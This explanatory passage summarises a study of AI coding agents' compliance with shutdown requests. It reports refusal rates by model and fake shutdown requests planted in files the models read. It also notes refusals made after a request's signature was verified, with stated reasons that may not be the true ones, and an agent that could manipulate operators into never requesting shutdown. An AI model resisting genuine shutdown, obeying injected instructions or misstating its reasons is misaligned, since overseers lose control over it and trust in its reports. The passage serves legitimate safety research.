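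In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and ran 63,000 tests across seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7%. Without the signature check, its rate rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%.

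In the same unsigned setting, Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none. A model that can't tell who sent a request can't obey all of its operators' requests without also obeying some from strangers.

In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the refusals came after the model had confirmed the signature showing that the request was genuine. The models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, but these explanations may not reflect why they refused. They complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the work. The off-switch game would predict this, because continuing would then have no value, but the researchers did not design the test to check that prediction.

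The experiment measures what Carey and Everitt call obedience, but not what they call vigilance. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.
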